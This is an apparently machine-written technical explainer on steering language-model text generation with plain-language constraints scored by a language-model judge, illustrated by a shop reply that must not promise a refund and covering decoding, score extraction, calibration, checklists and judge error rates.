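# Steering text generation with requirements stated in plain language and scored by a language model judge

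## How text generation works and where a judge can intervene

Given some text, a language model computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. A program generates text by running this computation, picking a piece, appending it, and repeating until the text is complete. In judge-based steering, a program also gives a language model the text, finished or not, along with a requirement in plain language, and the model outputs a judgment of whether the text meets the requirement. The program converts this judgment into a number, the *judge score*, and uses it to decide how to continue the text or which draft to keep.

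The *generator* is the model that writes the text, and the *judge* is the model that scores it. One model can be both. A *constraint* is a requirement the text should meet, and a *verbalised constraint* is an ordinary sentence or question that states the constraint for the judge.

### Choosing the next token

The pieces are *tokens*: words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens of thousands of entries. Write $x$ for the prompt and $y_{<t}$ for the *prefix*, the part of the text that comes before position $t$. The generator gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, its logit, and a normalising step converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The probability of a complete text $y$ is the product over its tokens:

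$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This leaves open which token to take. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. It takes little compute, but it can miss a highly probable text that begins with a less probable word, as *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out. Beam search reduces that risk by keeping several prefixes. It extends each with the possible next tokens, scores the results, and keeps the best few. It still doesn't guarantee the most probable text, which may not be desirable anyway. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) cites work on machine translation in which an exact search for the most probable output often returned an empty string. So a search can maximise a score and still produce useless text, even when the score is the generator's own probability.

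Sampling draws the next token at random, in proportion to its probability. Because the draws are random, repeated runs differ, and a judge can choose among the results. Dividing the logits by a number called the temperature concentrates the draw on the most likely tokens if the temperature is below one and spreads it out if the temperature is above one. Top-k sampling restricts the draw to the k most probable tokens, which can make the list of candidates short enough for a judge to score.

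### A reply that must not promise a refund

Suppose a shop uses a text generator to answer its customers. A customer writes that her kettle arrived broken and she wants her money back. The reply may apologise, explain how returns work or hand the case to a colleague, but it must not promise a refund.

Banning the word "refund" would let through some replies that promise one and block some that don't. "You'll have your money back by Friday" would get through, while "I can't promise a refund, but I've sent your photos to the returns team" would be blocked, even though it is what the shop wants. In *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021) objected to banned-word lists for offensive language on similar grounds, because a model can write offensive text using only innocent words, and because banning words also cuts the model off from topics that some applications need.

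A grammar, meaning a set of rules that fixes exactly which strings count as valid, does no better here. It can force the reply into a data record with a field that reads "refund promised: no", but it can't stop the message field next to it from promising a refund. A grammar could also restrict the generator to a list of approved replies, but that would leave little to generate. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (Ahmed, Belem and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes syntactic constraints, which determine which tokens are admissible at each position, from semantic constraints, which concern a property of the whole sequence. Often no particular token carries that property, as with the paper's example, the snarky tone of "he's got some attitude!" The same is true of promising a refund. After "We will", the reply might go on to "pay you back" or to "look into it", so there is no single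 word to refuse at that point.

The shop should put the instruction in the prompt, but an instruction only shifts the generator's probabilities, and nothing checks whether the output follows it. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Tan and colleagues, 2023) starts from the observation that prompts alone can fail to control even a fine-tuned model reliably.

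### The goal as a conditional distribution

Let $C$ be the event that the text meets the constraint. What the shop wants is the generator's own distribution over replies, conditioned on $C$. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(y \mid x, C) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\, p(C \mid x, y)}{p(C \mid x)} \;\propto\; p(y \mid x)\, p(C \mid x, y)$$

The first factor, $p(y \mid x)$, keeps the reply fluent and on the subject of the kettle. The second, $p(C \mid x, y)$, is the probability that this particular reply meets the constraint. A toy case with three possible replies and invented numbers shows the two at work:

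| Reply | $p(y \mid x)$ | $p(C \mid x, y)$ | Product | Share given $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You'll have your money back by Friday. | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.012 | 3% |
| The returns team will write to you within two days. | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.285 | 74% |
| I can't promise a refund, but I've sent your photos to the returns team. | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.090 | 23% |

The reply that the generator was most likely to produce now has almost no chance of appearing, while the relative odds of the other two stay roughly the same. The third remains possible even though it contains the word "refund".

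Steering text requires both the generator's probability for the text and the judge's score for how well it meets the requirement. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) warn in *Plug and Play Language Models* that raising only a classifier's score soon produces text to which the generator assigns low probability, and which fools the classifier but reads as nonsense. A high score can also go to useless text, since an empty reply meets a requirement not to promise a refund.

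Many methods raise the second factor to a power, $p(C \mid x, y)^{\lambda}$, where λ is the *steering strength*. At λ = 0 the generator writes as it would without steering, and at λ = 1 the formula is Bayes' rule. In the toy case, λ = 2 cuts the first reply's share from 3% to less than 0.1%. That is useful if the shop wants to be cautious, but the result is no longer the conditional distribution. For that reason, Yang and Klein (2021) don't make this adjustment in *FUDGE*, though they call it trivial to make.

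A simple way to sample from the conditional distribution is to write a complete reply, keep it with probability $p(C \mid x, y)$, and otherwise start again. The expected number of attempts is one divided by $p(C \mid x)$, the sum of the products in the table. Here that sum is 0.387, so the shop needs about 2.6 drafts per accepted reply. If only one reply in a thousand complied, it would need a thousand. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) presents a method intended to approximate the same distribution with much less computation, and most other steering methods are designed to do some version of this.

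The saving has to come from acting before the text is complete. Applied to a single token, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}, C) \;\propto\; p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\; p(C \mid x, y_{\le t})$$

The last term, the *prefix value*, is the probability that the finished text will meet the constraint, given its prefix and the way it will continue. After "I'm delighted to tell you that your money", the prefix value is probably already low, though the reply contains no promise yet. Computing it exactly requires checking every possible continuation, which Ahmed and colleagues note is intractable. Loula and colleagues show that token-by-token sampling is exact when the guiding score equals the prefix value, but that with a cruder substitute it can choose tokens that look fine at each step and still end with a text that fails the constraint.

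A second, less obvious approximation is to use the judge's score in place of $p(C \mid x, y)$, which is unknown even for finished text. The procedure therefore steers generation toward replies that the judge passes, which are the compliant replies only to the extent that the judge is right.

### From word lists to sentences

The earliest of these methods avoided that problem because a program could check their constraints exactly. *IFHierBench* (2026) traces these methods back to beam searches that forced required words or phrases into the output. Grammar-based methods use what *AGDecode* (2026) describes as a monitor, a procedure that tracks the tokens so far and determines which may come next. The decoder then removes all other tokens from the distribution. According to *GrammarRL* (2026), grammar-constrained decoding is widely used to guarantee valid SQL, program code and structured data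 formats. Such guarantees are worth having when a constraint is formal. In the keyword experiments of *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025), methods that paired a finite automaton with a tractable lookahead model included the required words every time, while earlier control methods had success rates of 47.0% to 98.8%.

Controlling tone, topic and toxicity required a different method, and from 2019 researchers used small classifiers, each trained for one attribute. In PPLM, by Dathathri and colleagues, the classifier could be a bag of topic words or a single layer on top of GPT-2. At each token, the system computed how to change the generator's internal activations to raise the classifier's score for the desired attribute, and adjusted them in that direction several times. This was slow. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) reported 3.1 seconds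 per token for PPLM on a larger GPT-2, compared with 0.06 for the unsteered model and 0.095 for its own method. That method ran a small language model with a label for the desired attribute and with a label for its opposite, then compared the two resulting distributions to classify every candidate token at once.

FUDGE, the method of Yang and Klein, introduced the idea of training a classifier to predict from a prefix whether the finished text will have the attribute. Each training prefix carries the label of the complete text it came from. In one test, each method had to complete a rhyming couplet in strict metre, given the first line of each of Shakespeare's 154 closing couplets. FUDGE succeeded on 44%, a fine-tuned generator on 21%, and PPLM on none.

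For the couplets, though, Yang and Klein trained three predictors on 10 million passages sampled from GPT-2 and used a rule-based checker to define success. The shop has no checker, and would need thousands of replies labeled by whether they promise a refund. If it later decided that agents may promise replacements but not refunds, it might need to relabel them. GeDi partly avoided the need for new labels, since a version trained on four topics could steer text towards a new topic from a keyword.

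Schick and colleagues gave an ordinary pretrained model a short description, such as "a threat", and asked whether a text contained it. They compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" and checked the answers against an automated toxicity-scoring service. The smallest GPT-2 did no better than chance. The largest model they tried, an 11-billion-parameter T5, agreed with the service 87.3% of the time on average across six attributes. Their steering method compared next-word probabilities with and without a prompt that encouraged the bad behaviour, and suppressed the words that the prompt made more likely. It didn't use the yes-or-no answers.

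*Controllable Text Generation with Language Constraints* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to specific prohibitions in plain English. When GPT-3, a 2020 model, was prompted to continue a list of British citizens without mentioning any politician, its output included a Prime Minister. The paper's solution split the problem much as above, with one term for the text and others for the topic and the prohibition. One version asked a model yes-or-no questions about the words it was about to write. *Unlocking Anticipatory Text Generation* (Tu, Yavuz and colleagues, 2023) wrote the whole constraint as a sentence and used a pretrained language model to score each prefix against it during decoding. The shop can then change its policy by editing the sentence.

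Constraints stated in plain language can also be used without a judge. In *Controlled Text Generation with Natural Language Instructions*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2023) took ordinary sentences, identified constraints that each one satisfied, wrote those constraints as instructions, and fine-tuned a generator on the pairs. The generator then decodes as usual, and no model checks the output. Zhou and colleagues present this as an improvement on decoding-time control, which they say can lower text quality, slow generation and handle new constraints poorly. The last objection is much weaker now that a judge can be given a new constraint as a sentence, but the other two still apply.

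### Where a judge can act

Many papers use language model judges without steering generation. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) has GPT-4o-mini rate finished passages from 0 to 10 on business and legal constraints, which would include the refund rule, and uses the ratings only to compare models. *Steerable by Design* (2026) uses one judge to grade replies and a second, smaller one to supply rewards for training an attacker. Training on a judge's rewards can aim at the same kind of reweighted distribution as steering does, which Welleck and colleagues derive for reinforcement learning from human feedback. But training changes the generator's weights, and so all its later replies, while steering leaves the weights unchanged and requires running the judge on every reply.

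A steering judge can act at four points. The most fine-grained is at each token, where the judge scores the text so far with each candidate token attached, and the score shifts that candidate's probability. This allows the earliest correction but requires the most judgements. FUDGE considered 200 candidates per step. At that rate, a 100-token reply would take 20,000 judgements, nearly all of them on unfinished sentences.

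Working by passage requires far fewer judgements. The generator writes several versions of the next sentence, the judge scores them, and the search continues from the best one or returns to an earlier point if all are bad. Five sentences with four versions each require 20 judgements, and the judge at least reads whole sentences.

The judge can also weight a population of partial texts that are generated in parallel. This procedure, called sequential Monte Carlo, copies promising texts and drops poor ones. Lew and colleagues applied it to steering large language models. It resembles a passage search, but it is meant to sample from the conditional distribution rather than find the single highest-scoring text. Ahmed and colleagues object that it can need very many partial texts, and that the texts left after a few rounds of selection may be nearly identical.

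Last, the judge can score finished drafts. In *best-of-N*, the generator writes N complete replies and the program keeps the one with the highest judge score. Alternatively, the generator can revise a draft that failed. Either way, the judge reads a complete reply and doesn't have to predict how it will continue. But it can't catch an error until the draft is finished, so if the first sentence promises the refund, the computation spent on the rest is wasted.

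Access to the generator often determines the choice before these considerations matter. Token-level steering needs the generator's next-token probabilities, and Welleck and colleagues observe that commercial interfaces increasingly withhold them. Judging drafts requires only sending text to the generator and receiving text back, so a team using such an interface may have to start with drafts.

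## Wording the requirement and turning the answer into a score

Wherever a program uses the judge, it must give the judge the requirement in words and convert the judge's answer into a number. Changing the wording or the conversion can change which reply the shop sends.

### Writing the constraint

The requirement "The reply must not promise a refund" is ambiguous when a draft makes a conditional promise, such as "If the returns team confirms the damage, we'll refund you in full." The shop may or may not want to allow that, and the judge can't determine which from the wording. A fuller version would be "The reply doesn't tell the customer that she will get her money back, even on a condition. It may explain how to ask for a refund."

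*GIM* (2026), a benchmark that uses language models to grade answers, requires each criterion to be clear, test exactly one aspect, be something a judge can assess as met or unmet, and not depend on the other criteria. "The reply is polite and doesn't promise a refund" tests two aspects, so if a reply fails, the verdict doesn't show whether it was rude, promised a refund, or both.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, give their judges two further conventions. A criterion with several parts holds only if every part holds, and a list that follows "such as" gives examples, so a response needn't contain all of them. They also tried adding an instruction about evidence, in two versions. The conservative version told the judge to accept only what the response showed directly, while the permissive version let it also accept what the response as a whole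 reasonably supported.

When a requirement prohibits something, the effect of telling the judge to be conservative and answer "no" when in doubt depends on how the criterion is phrased. Suppose drafts must not promise a refund, and one hints at it with "You won't be out of pocket." If the criterion is "promises a refund", the judge finds no direct promise and answers "no", so the draft passes. If the criterion is "makes no promise of a refund", the same instruction could lead the judge to answer "no" and fail the draft, because the hint leaves the matter in doubt.

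### The likelihood of a description

The main method of Tu and colleagues doesn't ask the judge a question. The program gives the judge the text and a separator token, then computes how probable a description of the constraint is as the continuation. When the output had to contain certain words, the description was "This will be a sentence with these concepts", followed by the words. Write $d$ for the description and $|d|$ for its number of tokens. The score is the average log-probability per token:

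$$R(y, d) = \frac{\log p(d \mid y, \text{separator})}{|d|}$$

Without the division, a long description would score lower than a short one just because it has more tokens. When every candidate is scored against the same description, the division only rescales the score.

If the description "This reply does not promise a refund" scores −2.1 after one draft and −2.4 after another, the first draft ranks higher. But $e^{-2.1}$, about 0.12, is a typical probability per token of the description, not the probability that the draft complies. Even a perfectly compliant draft will score well below the maximum, because the judge's probability is spread over all the other sentences that could follow the draft, many of them equally true of it. As *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025) points out, scores of this type run from minus infinity to zero, unlike ratings on a fixed scale. They also have no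 natural cut-off, so the shop would have to find a passing mark from replies it had already labelled.

The ranking can also be wrong. Words in a text tend to make the same words more likely afterwards, so "You'll get a refund on Friday" may raise the probability of a description containing "refund" more than "The returns team will write to you within two days" does, even though only the second reply complies. *STRIVE* (2026) offers some indirect evidence that likelihood is a poor guide to whether a text meets a requirement. On a test of graded plausibility with 120 sentences, its best method based on token probabilities reached 48% accuracy, while language models that judged the sentences directly reached 58% to 68%. However, the token-probability method used the likelihood of the sentences themselves, not of a description of a constraint.

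The score can still steer text because only the differences between candidates' log scores matter. Normalising the candidates' probabilities cancels any constant added to all their log scores. However, the size of the differences has no fixed relation to the chance of compliance, so λ = 1 no longer corresponds to Bayes' rule. Tu and colleagues chose λ by trying values on sample data.

### The probability of "Yes"

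A direct question produces a number that at least has the form of a probability. In the template of Schick and colleagues, the text comes first, in quotation marks. A line beginning "Question:" then asks, for example, "Does the above text contain a threat?", and the prompt ends with "Answer:". The program reads the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token and computes

$$s = \frac{p(\text{Yes})}{p(\text{Yes}) + p(\text{No})}$$

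Suppose the shop asks, "Does this reply avoid promising a refund?", and the judge gives "Yes" a probability of 0.42 and "No" a probability of 0.14. Then $s = 0.42 / 0.56 = 0.75$. The remaining 0.44 belongs to other tokens, such as "The" or "It", which might begin a full-sentence answer, and the formula leaves it out. Methods that add logarithms, including a yes-or-no variant that Tu and colleagues tried, use $\log 0.75 = -0.29$.

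Schick and colleagues called this procedure *self-diagnosis*. In 2021, they tested it on 20,000 sentences per attribute, all generated by GPT-2. These were the 10,000 sentences that Perspective API, a toxicity-scoring service, rated most likely to have the attribute and the 10,000 it rated least likely. The program counted an answer as positive when $s$ passed a threshold, which they set using 2,000 development examples. The largest T5 averaged 87.3% accuracy, and GPT2-XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, averaged 72.7%.

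Both figures should be read cautiously, because taking sentences from the two extremes probably left out many borderline cases and the labels were rough. Schick and colleagues cite a small sample in which the service's toxicity scores had a correlation of only 0.65 with human ratings, so some of the models' apparent errors may have been errors in the service's labels.

They then varied the template. Replacing "Yes" and "No" with "true" and "false" made little difference, as did most changes to individual words. Removing the quotation marks lowered accuracy slightly, and removing the words "Question:" and "Answer:" lowered it severely for almost every model. When the question asked only about "toxic language" without defining it, the smaller models did no better than chance, while the larger ones still worked reasonably well. These models had no instruction training, so current judges may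 react differently, but the shop can repeat the test cheaply on its own prompt.

One answer can correspond to several tokens, so Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, add up the probabilities of all the tokens that spell each verdict. If the judge in the example had also put 0.07 on a lowercase "no", the correct score would be 0.42 / 0.63, or 0.67. Some commercial interfaces return only the 20 most probable tokens, which may not include the answer the program needs. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026), which reads ratings in this way, gives a missing token a probability of 0.00001.

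If the interface returns no probabilities at all, the program can take the sampled answer as the score, but then it gets one bit per text and many ties. It can also sample repeatedly and use the share of "Yes" answers. With a true value of 0.75, ten samples give a standard error of about 0.14. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) describes a more efficient approach for interfaces that let the caller raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens. The program handicaps one answer, checks which one the judge now gives, and adjusts the handicap by binary search. The handicap at which the answer flips reveals the difference between the two logits, and hence $s$, because

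$$s = \sigma(z_{\text{Yes}} - z_{\text{No}}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where $z$ stands for a logit. Starting from a range of 30, eight calls narrow the difference to about 0.12.

A score of 0.75 means a 75% chance of compliance only if the judge is *calibrated*, so that about three quarters of the texts with that score comply. The same paper measured calibration for four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on two sets of factual questions, and found average gaps between score and actual frequency of 0.06 to 0.35. These gaps do no harm when a program only picks the highest-scoring draft, since rescaling the scores leaves their order unchanged, but they matter when the program multiplies $s$ by the generator's probability, as Bayes' rule requires. With labelled examples, the shop could fit a correction factor α and replace $s$ with $\sigma(\alpha\,\sigma^{-1}(s))$, a method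 called temperature scaling. An overconfident judge needs an α below one, and α = 0.5 would turn 0.75 into 0.63.

Even a carefully read score leaves out information that the judge has computed. Gulati and Wunder trained a classifier on the judge's internal activations and compared it with the "Yes" probability from the same prompt. When a person could review only 5% of the answers to mathematics problems, the classifier caught between 1.3 and 22.5 percentage points more of the errors, depending on the model and dataset. But it needed labelled answers and access to the model's internals, and it ranked answers less well when it had been trained on a different dataset. If the shop used such a classifier, it would lose much of the convenience of changing a rule by editing a sentence.

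### When the description names the fault

For toxicity, Tu and colleagues used the description "This will be a rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment." A high score now indicates the property that the generator should avoid, so the program has to subtract it:

$$\log p(y \mid x) - \lambda R(y, d)$$

Their general formula adds the score, which with this description would favour rude text. Their ranking test has the same problem, because it counts a pair as correct when the text defined as less toxic gets the higher score. Toxicity did fall when they steered with the score, so their code presumably had the sign right, but anyone who copied both the formula and the description would steer towards rude text.

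When a yes-or-no question asks about something unwanted, the program should score the answer "No" instead of changing the sign of the logarithm. If the shop asks, "Does this reply promise a refund?", and $s$ is the share of "Yes", the score it wants is $1 - s$, the share of "No". Two drafts with $s = 0.01$ and $s = 0.001$ are both almost certainly fine, and $\log(1 - s)$ is nearly zero for each. But $-\log s$ is higher by 2.3 for the second draft, which at λ = 1 multiplies its probability relative to the first by ten. Using $-\log s$ would therefore push the generator ever further from the subject of refunds, which the shop needs it to discuss.

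### Two labelled options

The program can also write out both alternatives and ask the judge to choose a letter, instead of asking for "Yes" or "No". In *RAIN*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2023) asked whether an assistant's response was harmful and offered "harmless" and "harmful" as options A and B. A choice of "harmless" scored +1 and a choice of "harmful" −1. The program then swapped the labels, asked again and averaged the two results. If the judge picks A both times, the response scores zero, which is appropriate because the judge's answers carried no information about the text.

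The preference for a letter can be large. In *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, swapping the labels changed the probability of the same answer by an average of 23.2 percentage points for Mistral 7B and 19.7 for Llama 3.1 8B, but only 5.6 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 4.0 for Gemma 2 9B. When the program can read token probabilities, it can average those:

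$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(s_{\text{A = complies}} + s_{\text{B = complies}}\right)$$

If a draft gets 0.85 with compliance as option A and 0.65 with compliance as option B, its score is the average, 0.75. The experiment instead assigned the labels at random for each question, which cancels the judge's bias towards one letter over a whole dataset. Steering compares individual drafts, so with random labels a draft could win just because compliance was assigned the favoured letter. Each draft therefore needs to be judged in both orders, which doubles the number of judge calls.

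### Ratings

A rating measures how well the text meets the requirement, for example on a scale from 1 to 5. The simplest approach is to use the number the judge writes as the score. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) sampled ten ratings for each response and found that even the most stable judges matched their own most frequent rating only 70% to 80% of the time. Judges also gave many responses the same rating.

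The alternative is to read the probability of every rating token and take the average:

$$\bar r = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{5} k\, p(k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{5} p(k)}$$

Suppose the judge gives one draft probabilities of 0.2 for a rating of 3, 0.5 for a 4 and 0.3 for a 5, and gives another draft 0.2 for a 2, 0.3 for a 3 and 0.5 for a 4. The most probable rating is 4 for both drafts, but their probability-weighted averages are 4.1 and 3.3. *TrustJudge* (2025) points out that very different distributions can share a most probable rating, so keeping only that rating discards the judge's uncertainty.

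In *G-Eval*, a widely known scoring method, the judge first writes out how it will evaluate the text, and the program then computes this average. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a final step that divides the average by the maximum rating, so on a scale from 1 to 5 the worst possible text scores 0.2. A program that multiplies the score by the generator's probability should use $(\bar r - 1)/4$ instead, so that the worst text gets zero.

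*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the average judgment with the most probable one. Four judges chose the better of two responses on two benchmarks with known preferences, and the average was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. When the judges rated each response separately from 1 to 9 without explanation, using the average raised accuracy on one benchmark from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o. Much of the gain came from breaking ties. The most probable ratings were equal for 35% of Llama's pairs and 17% of GPT-4o's, and on those pairs the average still picked the better response about 70% of the time. Widening the scale to 99 points lowered Llama's tie rate to 24% but raised GPT-4o's to 20%.

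They also tried lowering a response's average rating when the judge gave substantial probability to poor ratings, which improved accuracy by about half a point on the same benchmark. The shop might want such a penalty for another reason, since a small chance that a reply promises a refund could matter more to it than a slightly warmer tone.

The rating scale also affects how closely a model's scores match people's. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six models and twelve people rated 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Overall, the models agreed best with the people on 0–5 and worst on 0–10, although the best scale differed between tasks. All raters could use fractions, so the 0–5 scale's advantage didn't come from offering fewer values. On subjective tasks, a model's ratings were also inconsistent from one scale to another.

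A program that extracts a judge's rating from its response can mistake another digit for the rating, such as the 2 in "Step 2". To avoid this, *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* looks for the digit after the word "Score:".

A more basic difficulty with a rule like the shop's is that a rating is ambiguous. A 7 out of 10 could mean that the reply probably complies, or that it certainly contains a half-promise. Bayes' rule requires the probability that the reply complies, so the program can ask the judge for that as a percentage. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compared stated probabilities with token probabilities on 490 pairs of responses. The average calibration error was 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities. Responses that the token probabilities gave less than a 20% chance of winning, 3% on average, won 31% of the time.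 The advantage of stated probabilities may not carry over from choosing the better of two responses to checking a single text against a fixed rule.

### A critique with a verdict

The judge can also briefly explain its verdict. With Zhang and colleagues' default prompt, it returns an explanation followed by "true" or "false", which the program converts to 1 or 0. For example, the judge might write that "You'll have your money back by Friday" commits the shop to a refund. The explanation can help a person check the judge and a generator revise the draft.

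When the explanation comes first, it becomes part of the text from which the judge predicts the verdict. Having written that the sentence commits the shop, the judge will almost certainly answer "false", and the token probability will be close to zero or one. It no longer reflects the chance that the judge might have written a different explanation. To include that, the program has to sample several critiques and average their verdicts:

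$$s = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k, \qquad v_k \in \{0, 1\}$$

Wang and colleagues found that when GPT-4o gave a brief explanation before rating a response, the standard deviation of its rating distribution fell from 0.103 to 0.039 of the scale. Across all the judges, averaged ratings were more accurate without the explanation in 30 of 40 comparisons. These results cover brief explanations by models from 2024 or earlier, so they don't show that longer reasoning would hurt a current judge.

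### Checklists

A *checklist* splits a requirement into separate criteria, has the judge assess each one, and combines the verdicts. Zhang and colleagues use the formula

$$r = \frac{\sum_{k} w_k\, v_k}{\sum_{k} \max(w_k, 0)}$$

where $v_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that criterion $k$ holds and 0 otherwise, and $w_k$ is its weight. A criterion that describes a fault gets a negative weight. The denominator counts only positive weights, so a text with every merit and no fault scores 1. *LifeSearch* (2026) divides a weighted sum of pass-or-fail verdicts by the total weight in the same way.

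Suppose the shop gives 2 points for an apology, 3 for explaining what happens next, and −10 for promising a refund. A reply that does all three scores (2 + 3 − 10) / 5 = −1, and one that only explains what happens next scores 3 / 5 = 0.6. For an item with negative points, the judge must report whether the fault is present, not whether the reply is good. If the judge answers "true" to mean "this reply is fine", a reply that promises no refund loses ten points. Zhang and colleagues include examples in their prompt to prevent this confusion.

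If the weight on the rule is too small, other merits can outweigh a violation. If the shop had instead given 5 points for *not* promising a refund, a polite and informative reply that promised one would score 5 out of 10, the same as a curt reply whose only merit was following the rule. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) has a worked example with partial scores from 0 to 4. Two merits with weights of 10 and 5 score 4 and 2, and a fault with a weight of −10 scores 3. The total is (40 + 10 − 30) / 60, so an answer in which the judge found the fault "substantially present" still gets 33.3 out of 100. That is reasonable for grading essays, but for a rule that the shop can't break, the program should multiply the rest of the checklist by the score for the rule, or reject any draft that fails it.

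When every criterion is compulsory, the program can multiply the "Yes" probabilities or, equivalently, add their logarithms. This treats the criteria as independent. It also makes long checklists harsher, because five criteria at 0.9 each give a score of 0.59, and ten give 0.35.

A fixed checklist seems to make judges more consistent. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of open biomedical questions, first had judges rate answers freely on a few general qualities. Replacing these ratings with a checklist written once for each question raised the rank correlation between different judges from 0.35 to 0.82. The judges are all language models, though, so they could agree and still be making the same mistakes.

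### Changing the format of the verdict

Zhang and colleagues tested three of these choices while keeping the rest of the procedure fixed. Two small generators answered medical and scientific questions, and two judges, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and the larger GPT-OSS-20B, assessed the answers against checklists. Combining generators, judges and subjects gave eight settings. Three stronger models, GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, provided the correct labels, by majority vote for true-or-false verdicts and by averaging for ratings. "Accuracy" here means agreement with these models, which may differ from agreement with people. The researchers repeated each judgment five times to measure stability and counted how often two answers to the same question received identical total scores.

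| Change | Accuracy | Agreement between repeated judgments | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating from 0 to 10 instead of true or false | Higher in 3 of 4 settings with the smaller judge, lower in all 4 with the larger | Higher in 7 of 8 | Fewer in all 8 |
| Verdict before the critique instead of after it | Best of three formats in 5 of 8 | Highest with no critique at all | More in 6 of 8 |
| All criteria in one call instead of one call each | Lower in 7 of 8 | Lower in 7 of 8 | More in 7 of 8 |

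Ratings reduce ties because they allow more possible totals. Five equally weighted true-or-false criteria can produce only six different totals, while five ratings from 0 to 10 can produce 51. The gain in stability is harder to interpret because the two formats weren't tested in quite the same way. The researchers counted a change from 6 to 7 as 90% agreement, but a change from true to false as no agreement.

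Whether the judge writes its critique or its verdict first affects which errors it makes. The *false acceptance rate* is the share of violating texts that the judge passes, and the *false rejection rate* is the share of satisfying texts that it fails. Putting the verdict first lowered the false rejection rate and raised the false acceptance rate. After a false acceptance, the shop sends a customer a promise it never meant to make, while a false rejection usually requires another draft. The shop might therefore prefer the critique first, even where overall accuracy is slightly lower.

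A critique written after the verdict can't influence it, so any difference from a verdict without a critique must come from the prompt, which tells the judge to expect to justify itself. If the shop found that this format worked best, it could keep the prompt and stop the judge after the verdict to avoid generating the critique.

Putting all the criteria in one call saves more, but it made the smaller judge more lenient, especially towards criteria near the beginning and middle of the list. In one setting, the share of tied answers rose from 26.3% to 63.6%. The larger judge changed much less. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* nevertheless sends between 16 and 77 criteria in a single request, on the grounds that the judge can then see the whole answer when scoring each one. With lists that long, separate calls would be expensive. The shop has only a few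 criteria and could at least give the refund rule its own call.

Higher accuracy didn't always make a judge more useful. When Zhang and colleagues trained generators on the judges' scores, the larger judge's ratings produced better generators than its true-or-false verdicts in seven of eight comparisons, even though the ratings had been less accurate in every setting. Ties between verdicts are a likely reason, since the training method relies on score differences between answers to the same question. A steering program needs such differences too, because it has no basis for choosing among candidates that all receive the same score. To choose among finished drafts, the researchers asked judges for a single overall score from 0 to 100.

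## How accurately judges check finished text

Finished text is the easiest case for a judge. One that often errs here deserves even less trust when it scores half a sentence.

### Two kinds of error

The false acceptance rate (FAR) is the share of violating texts that the judge passes, and the false rejection rate (FRR) is the share of satisfying texts that it fails. Many papers instead report sensitivity (1 − FRR) and specificity (1 − FAR). *Balanced accuracy* is the average of these two, so a balanced accuracy of 95% means that the two error rates average 5%.

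Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, can be high even when the judge misses every violation. For *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026), people labelled 653 constraints as met ("yes"), partly met or not met, and 555 of the labels are "yes". A judge that always answered "yes" would be 85.0% accurate. Only three of the eleven judge configurations tested beat that figure, and the best reached 85.8%. The other eight still have some use because they caught some violations, though they also rejected some good text.

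For this reason, Lee and colleagues also report macro-F1. The F1 score for a label is the harmonic mean of the share of the judge's uses of the label that are correct and the share of cases deserving the label that receive it. Macro-F1 averages these scores across the labels, so rare labels count as much as "yes". A judge that always answered "yes" would score 0.31, while the tested judges scored 0.44 to 0.64.

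A judge's errors also distort any estimate of how often a generator complies. If a share $\theta$ of the shop's replies comply, the judge passes a share

$$p = \theta\,(1 - \text{FRR}) + (1 - \theta)\,\text{FAR}$$

If 95% of replies comply and the judge has a false rejection rate (FRR) of 10% and a false acceptance rate (FAR) of 20%, it passes only 86.5% of replies. Anyone who knows both error rates can calculate the true compliance rate from the judge's pass rate $p$, using $\theta = (p - \text{FAR})/(1 - \text{FAR} - \text{FRR})$. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a corrected estimate with a confidence interval that allows for error rates measured on a limited number of human-labelled texts.

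### Accidental and deliberate violations

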